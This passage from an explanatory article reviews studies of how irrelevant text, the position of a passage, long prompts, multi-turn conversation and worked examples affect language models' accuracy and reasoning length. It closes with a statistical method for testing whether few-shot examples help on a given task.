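Shi and colleagues' choice of problems probably exaggerates the drop, because they kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. The same one-example prompt scored 60.3% on a broader set of GSM8K problems, so some of the 95 successes may have been lucky, and even a harmless rewording might have made those answers wrong.

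They also tried two remedies: adding an irrelevant sentence to the worked example, with a solution that ignored it, and telling the model before the example that it could ignore irrelevant information.

| | No instruction | Instruction to ignore irrelevant information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary example | 72.4% | 77.8% |
| Example with an irrelevant sentence | 76.8% | 78.1% |

On this test, adding an example that showed the model what to ignore raised accuracy by about five points, and adding a one-line instruction worked equally well. Using both added almost nothing more. Neither remedy lowered accuracy much on ordinary GSM8K problems.

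### Why text that resembles the question does more harm

Accuracy fell to 63.1% with irrelevant sentences on the same topic as the problem, and to 80.7% with sentences on other topics, such as someone's shoe size. It fell to 68.3% with sentences about a relative or neighbor of a person in the problem, and to 76.6% with sentences about strangers. The choice of problems can't explain these differences, because both kinds of sentence were added to the same problems.

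Attention offers one explanation. In the earlier illustration, an important token scored 8 higher than each of 1,000 others and received 75% of the attention weight. Adding one more token that matches the question equally well would reduce that share to 43%, about as much as adding 3,000 ordinary tokens would.

A similar sentence, unlike random words, may also contain a detail the model can use by mistake. With a different prompt for the soap problem, the model mistook the neighbor's 10 months for the time between Maria's purchases.

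But related text can also help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) measured how text placed before a short factual prompt changes the score a model gives the correct next word. Irrelevant or random text lowered that score slightly in all but one of the models. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama 3.1 8B favored words such as "love" and "football". With a sentence about Russia and Russian placed first, it favored "Spanish". The added sentence showed what kind of answer to give, as a few-shot example does, even though it didn't contain the answer.

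Resemblance therefore seems to do the most harm when the text offers a competing answer. This would also explain why book passages hurt most models in the tests by Levy and colleagues more than paragraphs from the same task did, as those paragraphs didn't answer the question.

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) tested how 18 models handle misleading sentences in long prompts. The models had to find the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, which was to write every week. The researchers hid the sentence with this answer among essays or scientific papers, along with up to four similar sentences that did not answer the question, such as advice from a professor or a high-school classmate. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with the length of the prompt. When models failed, Claude models more often responded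 that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

Similarity between the correct sentence and the surrounding text had a less consistent effect. In essays on themes similar to the writing advice, models had more trouble finding a sentence of that advice than a sentence about scientific search. In scientific papers, they found both about equally well. All 18 models also did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent text, a result the report doesn't explain.

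Hong, Troynikov and Huber work for Chroma, which sells search software and benefits if customers send models short, selected passages instead of whole documents. Their report also presents most results as charts, with few exact scores. Its main findings are more credible because academic studies, including one by Shi and colleagues, support them.

### Facts in the middle of a prompt

The best-known evidence on position comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave models 20 Wikipedia passages for each, about 3,000 tokens in total. Exactly one passage held the annotated answer. Search software had picked the other 19 because they were relevant to the question but didn't contain that answer. Liu and colleagues then moved the correct passage from place to place:

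| Correct passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 1.3 | LongChat-13B | MPT-30B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st of 20 | 75.8% | 59.9% | 68.6% | 53.7% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% | 57.4% | 51.8% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% | 55.3% | 52.2% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.5% | 52.7% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% | 55.0% | 56.3% |
| No passages at all | 56.1% | 48.3% | 35.0% | 31.5% |
| Only the correct passage | 88.3% | 76.1% | 83.4% | 81.9% |

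GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 22 points lower when the answer was in the tenth passage than when it was in the first, and lower than when it was given no passages. The prompt included an instruction to use only the passages, which may have made the model less likely to answer from memory.

Position changed the scores of Claude 1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct by less than five points. Adding the other 19 passages lowered both models' scores much more. Even with the correct passage in the best position, Claude scored 16 points lower than when it saw that passage alone, and MPT scored nearly 26 points lower.

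The effect of position persisted when Liu and colleagues shuffled the other passages and told the models that the order was random. Replacing those passages with random ones from Wikipedia raised accuracy for every model, which again shows that related text does more harm than unrelated text, but the models still had trouble using information in the middle of the prompt. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a context window four times as large did no better on the same prompts.

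The effect of position also depends on the model and the prompt length. Llama 2 7B did better only with information near the end of the prompt, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions did better with information near either end. *HELMET* (2024) extended such tests to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end. In long prompts, they often did better with facts in the middle than with facts at the start.

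### When the question and the evidence share few words

In many tests that hide a sentence in a long text, the question uses nearly the same words as the hidden sentence, so the model can find it by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this overlap. In one example, the model has to identify which character has been to Helsinki from a hidden sentence stating that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so it has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

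GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% in short prompts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. At that length, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half their short-prompt scores. Hong, Troynikov and Huber object that most of the questions test outside knowledge as well as word matching, but that can't explain the decline because a model needs the same knowledge at every length.

The attention illustration suggests why wording matters so much. If the important token's score exceeds that of each of 1,000 others by 5 instead of 8, its share of the attention weight falls from 75% to 13%. A weaker match with the question therefore makes the model much more sensitive to the amount of surrounding text.

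Small open models still have this problem. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two of them on NoLiMa and on an ordinary question-answering task from RULER:

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
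| Qwen3-4B, RULER | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

Such small models may score low at 4,000 tokens partly because they don't know some of the facts, but the further fall beyond that length must have another cause. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by about a tenth on RULER and by more than half on NoLiMa.

Automatically shortening the prompt doesn't necessarily help. LLMLingua-2, a tool that deletes words it rates as unnecessary, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average from 28.5% to 19.7% on NoLiMa and from 79.6% to 51.0% on the RULER task. The paper's own method, which uses the question to adjust how the model encodes positions, raised the NoLiMa average to 46.1%.

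### What has changed since 2023

Models have become much better at finding one clearly worded fact. According to *TimeStampEval* (2025), Claude 2.1 found only 27% of hidden sentences in an early test, while Claude 3 Opus later found over 99%. OpenAI reports that GPT-4.1 found them every time, anywhere in a million tokens. *Context Rot* tested 11 positions for the hidden sentence and found no notable difference between them.

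Training probably accounts for much of this progress. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes training Mistral 7B on questions whose answers came from short passages within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. This training largely removed the model's weakness in using information from the middle of its context, so that weakness isn't an unavoidable result of the transformer's design.

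Position still matters on some other tasks. Hong and colleagues had models copy a long series of identical words with one different word among them. Models were most likely to place the odd word correctly when it came near the beginning. Some of the recent models that Zhang and colleagues tested were also sensitive to the position of the question.

Tasks that combine several facts also remain harder. *Sequential-NIAH* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and all became less accurate as they had to find more facts. Hong and colleagues gave models 306 questions about past chats, some of which required calculating with dates or combining several conversations. Every model did better with about 300 tokens of relevant text than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. Thinking raised scores on both versions, but models still did worse with the full history. In one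 case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history lacked the dates it needed, although they were there.

Irrelevant facts in maths problems still interfered with models' reasoning in 2025. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built artificial word problems with a controlled number of irrelevant facts. These facts affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractions improved accuracy, even on problems unlike those in the training data.

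The size of these effects in the leading models of late 2026 is uncertain. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a context window of a million tokens for Anthropic's top public model, almost 500 times that of GPT-3. But a model with a large window may not use all of it well, and none of the studies above tested this model. Harder tests include OpenAI-MRCR, where a model has to pick out one particular request, such as the third, from many similar ones in a long conversation, and Graphwalks, where it has to trace connections through a large network.

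*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) presents a Stanford leaderboard that uses five tasks, including OpenAI-MRCR, and notes that models could still improve on many of them. Scores on Graphwalks are harder to interpret because a longer prompt contains a larger network, which makes the problem harder.

Reports from practice suggest that irrelevant and conflicting text still causes trouble. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) lists both among the ways long prompts fail. The talk's main example, however, is an older case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while playing an early *Pokémon* game, spent many hours looking for tea, an item that players need only in a 2004 remake.

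### Instructions, examples and the question

A few-shot prompt has several of the features that caused trouble in these tests. The examples take up most of the prompt, resemble the question and often separate it from the instructions. Each example also contains a complete answer, which a model may copy if it mistakes the new problem for the example.

The usual layout puts the question last, where most models use information well. This may be why tens of thousands of tokens of solved GSM8K problems did so little harm in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. A model that can already solve the problem also doesn't need information from the examples. Position should matter more when an example supplies something the model lacks. For instance, if only one of 30 examples shows a rule of an unfamiliar notation, a model may fail to use it when that example is in the middle of the prompt. This is an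 inference from tests of document search, not a measured effect on worked examples. It is also separate from the effect of the examples' order on accuracy.

Irrelevant details within the examples can also mislead a model. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four example film reviews and added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to those with one of the two labels. They then added it to new reviews that had the other label. The accuracy of OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, fell from 91.6% to 60.5%. The effect was strongest when the added text came at the end. These models were small and old, and the task had no written steps, but a similar risk could arise if all the examples with one kind of answer share an accidental feature.

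There is little direct evidence on where to put instructions. The most relevant figures come from Shi and colleagues, who compared prompts with one and four worked examples. Their instruction to ignore irrelevant information always came before the examples:

| Problems with an irrelevant sentence | Examples | Without instruction | With instruction | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 1 | 73.6% | 79.0% | 5.4 |
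| Two steps | 4 | 78.0% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| More than two steps | 1 | 70.8% | 76.0% | 5.2 |
| More than two steps | 4 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 1.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that more examples can make a model easier to distract, but their results are mixed. Without the instruction, four examples did better than one on two-step problems. The pattern is clearer with the instruction, which helped much less when four examples followed it. This could be because the instruction was farther from the question or because of the content of the examples. The four examples included longer solutions than the single one, and none of the prompts put the instruction after the examples.

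Liu and colleagues tested a related change by putting the question both before and after the material. In one task, models had to find the value paired with a given code in a list of 300 pairs of random codes. With the question only at the end, the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored as low as 45.6%, depending on the position of the pair. With the question in both places, it scored 100%. As with repeated prompts, the early copy lets the model process each pair after it has read the requested code. On the 20 Wikipedia passages, however, the change raised accuracy slightly when the answer was at the very beginning and lowered it slightly otherwise.

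Putting the question early thus helps a model find an exact match, but there is less reason to expect it to help with reasoning. Similarly, Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt raised accuracy mostly when models answered directly. None of these experiments compares the same instruction before and after a set of worked examples. The preference for recent text in *HELMET* suggests that an instruction may work better after a long set of examples, or both before and after it. Repeating a short instruction adds only a few tokens, but its benefit for few-shot reasoning is still a guess.

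## How surrounding text shortens a model's reasoning

Long or irrelevant text in a prompt can make a reasoning model think less about the question, even when the model identifies the text as irrelevant. Most of the thinking it skips is checking, which matters more on hard problems.

### The same problem in four settings

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev gave five reasoning models the same problems in four settings:

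- alone
- after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, under the heading "Old data"
- as the second turn of a conversation that began with a different problem
- paired with another problem in one prompt, so that the model had to solve both

Their main test was IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems with short answers. Each cell gives accuracy, then the average number of thinking tokens per problem:

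| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | Second turn | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5%, 28,771 | 67.8%, 16,415 | 67.0%, 17,404 | 62.4%, 20,165 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7%, 9,240 | 67.0%, 6,252 | 71.0%, 7,530 | 52.8%, 5,635 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8%, 24,180 | 64.0%, 11,876 | 69.3%, 19,831 | 64.0%, 17,408 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8%, 23,090 | 80.3%, 19,879 | 82.5%, 21,693 | 67.0%, 13,653 |
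| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8%, 29,615 | 70.8%, 23,380 | 72.8%, 30,421 | 65.0%, 19,630 |

Every model did best when given the problem alone. When Shakespeare text came before the problem, the models' thinking was 14% to 51% shorter, and the models whose thinking shrank most also lost the most accuracy. Running out of tokens can't explain this, because the models could use up to 80,000 thinking tokens and almost never reached that limit. Kimi K2 Thinking was an exception in the second-turn setting, where its thinking was slightly longer but it still scored two points lower.

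Pairing lowered accuracy most, but it also changes the task, because the model must produce two answers. On a coding test, gpt-oss-120b solved 89% of problems when given one at a time. When given pairs, it solved 86% of the second problems but only 51% of the first. Since the loss was mostly in the first answer, it may come from the output format and not from the reasoning.

On GPQA Diamond, the models differed more. After Shakespeare text, gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 78.3% to 57.6% and its thinking fell from 10,762 tokens to 3,711, while Gemini 3 Flash still scored 89.6% with 16% less thinking. In the second-turn setting, Gemini 3 Flash used 74% less thinking and lost less than a point, so most of its original thinking was evidently unnecessary. The results for gpt-oss-120b suggest that accuracy depends on more than the length of the thinking. It used 4,476 thinking tokens in the second-turn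 setting, only 765 more than after Shakespeare text, but scored 15 points higher.

Adding even a few hundred tokens of Shakespeare to the prompt cut Qwen3.5-27B's thinking on MATH-500 by 18%, and longer passages cut it by about half. With thinking turned off, the model's replies became only 19% shorter. Shakespeare also shortened the thinking of all three reasoning versions of Olmo 3, but a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model without a thinking phase wrote longer replies.

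### Less checking after the first answer

A reasoning model often reaches an answer early and spends the rest of its thinking phase checking it. Rodionov and colleagues located the first candidate answer in each chain of thought on MATH-500:

| Model | Tokens to first answer, alone | Tokens to first answer, after Shakespeare | Tokens after first answer, alone | Tokens after first answer, after Shakespeare |
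|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 797 | 698 | 2,624 | 1,677 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 | 516 | 4,115 | 2,029 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656 | 638 | 1,273 | 589 |

The models reached their first answer 3% to 12% sooner, but they wrote 36% to 54% less after it.

The added text might have this effect only indirectly, by leading the model into a line of reasoning that happens to need less checking. To rule this out, Rodionov and colleagues ran a resampling test with Qwen3-32B:

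1. They collected chains of thought that the model had written with extra text in the prompt.
2. They deleted the last 64 tokens of each chain.
3. They had the model write 64 new tokens, with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt.

| In the new 64 tokens | No added text | 128 tokens added | 16,000 tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ended its thinking | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| Contained "but" | 46% | 38% | 20% |
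| Contained "maybe" | 23% | 17% | 9% |
| Contained "wait" | 11% | 10% | 5% |

The model was continuing the same reasoning each time, so the added text must have made it more likely to stop. Two other models gave less uniform results. With chains that Gemma 4 31B had written alone, adding Shakespeare hardly changed how often the model stopped (35.0% without, 35.5% with), but adding an earlier turn of conversation raised the share to 56.8%.

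The added text also made Qwen3-32B more confident in the same unfinished reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues interrupted chains that the model had written from the problem alone and had it rate its confidence on a ten-level scale. It gave its highest rating to 62.0% of the chains when the prompt contained only the problem, and to 90.4% when the prompt also contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Greater confidence could explain why the model stops sooner, but the test doesn't establish causation. Confusion is a less likely explanation, because the model mentioned the plays only briefly in its chains, for example to note that *Coriolanus* had nothing to do with a geometry problem.

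### Harder problems and attempted remedies

Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 olympiad problems 50 times each with and without surrounding Shakespeare text, using Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy fell mostly on problems of medium and high difficulty, as one would expect if the models stop checking their answers. If checking corrects half of wrong first answers, for example, it adds 2.5 percentage points to accuracy when 95% of first answers are right and 25 points when 50% are.

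The simplest remedy was to make the model check again. Rodionov and colleagues took the chains written after Shakespeare and added "Wait, let's check everything again." They then let the model continue, either with Shakespeare still in the prompt or without it:

| Model | After Shakespeare | Extra check, Shakespeare kept | Extra check, Shakespeare removed | Problem alone from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
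| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Gemma recovered most of what it had lost once the Shakespeare plays were removed. Qwen recovered less than a quarter, so either the plays had harmed its earlier reasoning or it often failed to correct a wrong answer it had written.

An instruction to use the maximum possible effort had mixed results. With Shakespeare in the prompt, it raised Gemma's accuracy from 67.0% to 70.9% and Qwen's from 67.8% to 70.5%, even though Qwen's reasoning became slightly shorter. It made gpt-oss-120b's reasoning 14% longer, but accuracy fell from 64.0% to 61.8%.

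Fine-tuning restored the length of the thinking but not all of the accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained an Olmo 3 reasoning model further on problems with irrelevant text or earlier turns in front of them. These are its results on MATH-500:

| Prompt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 94.5%, 2,671 tokens | 96.1%, 2,869 tokens |
| After 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 91.4%, 1,908 tokens | 93.8%, 2,806 tokens |
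| After 32,000 tokens of conversation | 89.1%, 1,611 tokens | 89.8%, 2,606 tokens |

After fine-tuning, a long conversation barely shortened the model's thinking but still lowered its score by 6.3 points, compared with 5.4 before fine-tuning. This is the study's best evidence that shorter thinking explains only part of the drop. The extra text also seems to make each token of thinking less useful, and the test with the extra check suggests the same.

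### Finding facts after a stretch of reasoning

Reasoning can in turn make it harder for a model to use its prompt. In the *RecaLLM* lookup tests, by Whitecross and Rahimi, models did much worse when they first had to solve a maths problem to find the key. These are the average scores with prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens:

| Model | Direct lookup | Lookup after a maths problem | The same, with the start of the entry supplied |
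|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 27.1% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 33.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2% | 47.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9% | 53.4% | 52.5% |

For the last column, Whitecross and Rahimi used only problems the model had solved correctly. They interrupted the output where the lookup began and inserted the key and the start of its table entry. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly found that the key was 2880, listed more than 250 keys and then made up the value. It gave the same made-up value when Whitecross and Rahimi supplied the key and the start of its entry.

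In the four set-ups in the table, models wrote only about 240 to 1,260 more tokens of reasoning than in direct lookups, very little compared with the length of the prompt. Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that the reasoning contains material similar to the lookup table, which then competes with the correct entry. That may be right, but the amount of reasoning isn't the whole cause. An R1-distilled model's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 32.0% even though it wrote about 2,000 fewer tokens than in direct lookups. Much of that drop came from lookups it never attempted, since it tried one in only 41% of the cases where it had solved the maths problem.

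Training Qwen2.5-7B to quote from the prompt during its reasoning raised its accuracy on the combined task from 23.0% to 97.6% with short prompts, though the training included tasks of this kind. Across all prompt lengths, accuracy averaged 92.8% when the training forced the quotations to be exact and 72.1% when it did not.

Few-shot prompts could fail in a similar way when the model needs something from an example halfway through a solution, such as a rule of notation. The closest evidence comes from tests in *HELMET* where examples pair texts with arbitrary numbers. Training with quotations raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on these tests from 3.0% to 64.1%. All these models are small, and the tests don't show how large the problem is for leading models.

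### Instructions spread over several turns

In a conversation, the surrounding text includes the model's own earlier replies. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one GSM8K problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. In later turns, the user reveals that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

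Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower in relative terms than with the full instruction. When the models received the same pieces as a list in a single prompt, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording wasn't the main cause. The results on GSM8K problems were typical:

| Model | Full problem | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
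| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 62.6% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7% | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2% | 89.3% | 64.3% |
| o3 | 81.6% | 80.0% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 92.9% | 67.3% |

This loss has a different cause from the one in the Shakespeare tests. Models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and kept relying on it after the user had supplied the facts. o3 and R1 did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The models could still do well on a good run, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points.

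Laban and colleagues tested conversations that ended with a message repeating every piece of the instruction. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when the same list opened a new conversation. The model had all the information in its last message both times, so the earlier turns lowered its score by about 14 points. Starting a new conversation with the complete problem should therefore work better than repeating the problem in the old one.

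Newer models still do worse when instructions arrive in pieces. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports losses of 14 to 22 points for five models. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to a breakdown in communication between user and model, and they reduced it by rewriting the user's messages as explicit instructions. The training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance. Both results suggest that the models can solve these tasks but do so unreliably in conversation.

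Very long conversations can reduce accuracy even more. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of three models fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. In a further test, replacing the history with a verified summary of the current state improved results over turns 21 to 100 by 58 points for Llama 3 70B and 63 for Gemma 3 12B. The summary is shorter than the history and also free of the model's earlier mistakes, so the gain doesn't come from length alone.

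### When surrounding text lengthens thinking

Irrelevant text doesn't always shorten a model's reasoning. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, asked R1 100 factual questions, each with a passage that was meant to supply the answer. R1's responses averaged 199 tokens when the passage was correct, 219 when it was false and 1,311 when it was irrelevant. With irrelevant passages, R1 nearly always answered that it didn't know.

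The results probably differ from those of the Shakespeare tests because the model has to do more with the text. A model may need only one sentence to dismiss a play placed before a maths problem, but when the prompt presents a passage as the source of the answer, the model has to check whether the answer is there. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation remains untested.

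Examples that contradict what R1 knows also made it think longer. Marjanović and colleagues gave it 32 film reviews labelled positive or negative, with no other instructions, and reversed some of the labels. They scored its answers against the true labels:

| Reversed labels | Accuracy | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
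| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

R1's reasoning was longest when most, but not all, of the labels were wrong, so no simple rule fitted. In one case, it concluded that the label depended on whether the review contained an even number of *e*'s. When all the labels were reversed, it usually followed the reversed rule, which it found with less reasoning.

When Marjanović and colleagues hid an invented fact about the user in 120,000 tokens of other documents, R1 found it in 95 of 100 cases. In some of the failures, the long prompt caused R1 to ignore the question and write incoherent text. When asked what most affected the user's mood, for example, it broke off mid-sentence and began a programming tutorial in Chinese.

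R1's own reasoning could have the same effect. In another test, Marjanović and colleagues told R1 to state a historical fact, solve ten AIME problems and then repeat the fact. In 30% of 50 attempts, it never stated a fact at the start. In the rest, it repeated the fact correctly about 85% of the time. Some of the failures were again gibberish.

### Whether worked examples shorten thinking in the same way

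Worked examples are relevant to the question, unlike Shakespeare, but they may still have the same effect. Rodionov and colleagues came closest to testing this when they replaced the plays with lemmas (minor theorems used to prove larger ones) and their proofs, all from olympiad mathematics:

| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | After lemmas and proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8%, 24,180 tokens | 64.0%, 11,876 tokens | 63.5%, 11,055 tokens |
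| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5%, 28,771 tokens | 67.8%, 16,415 tokens | 68.0%, 15,465 tokens |

Mathematics from the same field shortened thinking slightly more than Shakespeare did and lowered accuracy by about the same amount. A long set of worked examples could therefore also shorten thinking and lower accuracy if it contains nothing the model needs. But Rodionov and colleagues didn't choose lemmas to help with the problems, and a proof isn't laid out as a question with its answer. The test therefore doesn't show what well-chosen examples would do.

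In other studies, accuracy rose as thinking got shorter, as when Chung and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 128 worked examples instead of 16. The shorter thinking doesn't prove that the model learned a method, since the lemmas in the lemma test also shortened thinking but didn't raise accuracy. In the distilled models that Ge and colleagues tested, thinking probably got shorter because the examples stopped repetitive loops.

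The length of a model's thinking therefore doesn't show whether a prompt helped. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's accuracy fell when its thinking went beyond a certain range, which differed between problems. This may be partly because chains that have gone wrong tend to run longer. But on GSM8K, where R1 used 1,388 tokens on average, the researchers could cut its output by nearly half without much loss of accuracy.

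Where in its reasoning a model saves tokens could be more informative than how many it saves. If examples teach a method, the model should reach its first candidate answer sooner, and that answer should be right more often. If the examples only make the prompt longer, the model should reach its first answer at about the same point but check it less, as happened with Shakespeare. Chung and colleagues report only the total number of thinking tokens, which can't distinguish these two cases.

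## Testing whether examples help on a given task

The effect of examples depends on the model, the task and the examples themselves, so published results can't establish whether they will help in a new application. A small test can, but it has to do more than compare prompts with and without examples, because adding examples changes the format of the answers, the length of the prompt and the information in it all at once.

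### Four prompts that separate the effects

The test uses the same questions with four prompts:

| Prompt | Text before the question |
|---|---|
| Bare question | Nothing |
| Format instruction | An exact description of how the answer should end |
| Filler | The format instruction, plus unrelated text as long as the examples |
| Worked examples | The format instruction, plus k worked examples |

An instruction to reason step by step should appear in all four prompts or in none. The examples must come from questions outside the test, and the test must be hard enough to leave room for improvement.

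Each effect is then a difference between two scores:

| Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Format instruction − bare question | Format |
| Filler − format instruction | Length |
| Worked examples − filler | Content |
| Worked examples − format instruction | Whether the examples are worth adding |

Suppose the prompts score 70%, 78%, 75% and 79%, in the order of the first table. The prompt with examples scores 9 points higher than the bare question, because format adds 8 points, length subtracts 3 and content adds 4. Someone who already uses the format instruction would gain only 1 point from the examples.

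The filler should be ordinary text instead of blank space, but ordinary text can also affect the results. Running the test with two kinds of filler, such as a novel and a set of unrelated proofs, would show how much the choice matters. The filler and the examples should have the same number of tokens, since two texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens.

Scrambled examples contain the same words as the real ones, but they are more useful as a fifth prompt than as a replacement for filler. They still show the model a series of questions and answers, and often how an answer should end. When Cheng and colleagues masked everything in their examples except the closing phrase, some of the apparent benefit remained. If scrambled examples do as well as intact ones, the content of the steps probably didn't matter, but the examples may still have helped by showing the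 format. Scrambled steps can also do harm if the model imitates them.

The same test can include other prompts. A written description of the rules would show whether the examples convey anything that a shorter text can't. Reciting the evidence in a fresh prompt and turning examples into notes before solving, both described earlier, could also be tested.

### How many questions are enough

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

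√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. It is about 9 points at 50% accuracy on the 30 problems of an AIME test, and about 0.8 points at 90% accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. A five-point difference between two prompts is therefore weak evidence on AIME, but strong evidence on GSM8K, that one prompt is better.

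Because both prompts face the same questions, it's possible to do better than comparing two overall scores. Suppose that 500 questions give these results:

| | Right with examples | Wrong with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right without examples | 382 | 18 |
| Wrong without examples | 30 | 70 |

Accuracy rises from 80.0% to 82.4%. The 452 questions with the same result under both prompts say nothing about which prompt is better, so only the other 48 count. The examples fixed 30 and broke 18. If they made no real difference, each of the 48 would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test compares the gap with what chance would produce:

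z = (30 − 18) / √(30 + 18) ≈ 1.73

This gives a p-value of about 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. The formula is approximate; an exact calculation gives about 0.11. Either way, the 2.4-point gain is suggestive but not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.3 to 5.1 points.

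Running both prompts on the same questions makes the test much more sensitive. The standard error of the difference is 1.4 points here, compared with 2.5 if each prompt had its own set of 500 questions. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the examples would fix 60 answers and break 36, and the p-value would fall to about 0.014. A test needs about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size. Many small differences in published comparisons come from tests with far fewer.

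### Repeated runs and example orders

A model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Researchers used to avoid this with greedy decoding, usually by setting the temperature to zero, but that option is disappearing. GPT-6.2 doesn't support the temperature setting, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* says the setting has no effect on its V4 models in thinking mode. Testers can instead run each question several times, as Meincke and colleagues did with 25 attempts per question and prompt.

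Repeating each question reduces only the error from randomness in the model's answers. If a model has an even chance on each of 30 problems, 25 attempts per problem cut the standard error from 9 points to under 2, but if it always solves half of them and never solves the rest, the standard error stays at 9 points. Five attempts at each of 500 questions therefore shouldn't be treated as 2,500 separate questions. Evaluators should average the attempts on each question, then compare the two prompts question by question.

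The accuracy measure should also fit the application. When Meincke and colleagues told o4-mini to think step by step, the share of questions it got right more than half the time rose by 5.6 points, nearly twice the gain in its average accuracy. With the same instruction, the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right at least 90% of the time fell by 7.1 points, more than twice the fall in its average. A threshold of more than half suits an application that takes a vote over several answers, and a stricter one suits an application in which every answer has to be right. Choosing the measure after seeing the results makes it easier to find a difference that isn't real.

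Each attempt can also use the examples in a different order. In tests by Li and colleagues, changing only the order produced a standard deviation of 1.4 points on GSM8K. Averaging over five orders would reduce that to about 0.6. If an application will always use one fixed prompt, its developers can test just that prompt, but the result is weak evidence about examples in general.

### Token limits and the cost of examples

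A limit on output length can spoil the comparison if it cuts off more answers under one prompt than under another. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that the limit in Anthropic's software covers both thinking and the visible answer. Responses that hit the limit are labeled, so they are easy to count for each prompt. DeepSeek recommends a context window of at least 384,000 tokens for the highest thinking level of its V4 models. Reading some of the answers marked wrong under each prompt can also reveal errors in answer extraction.

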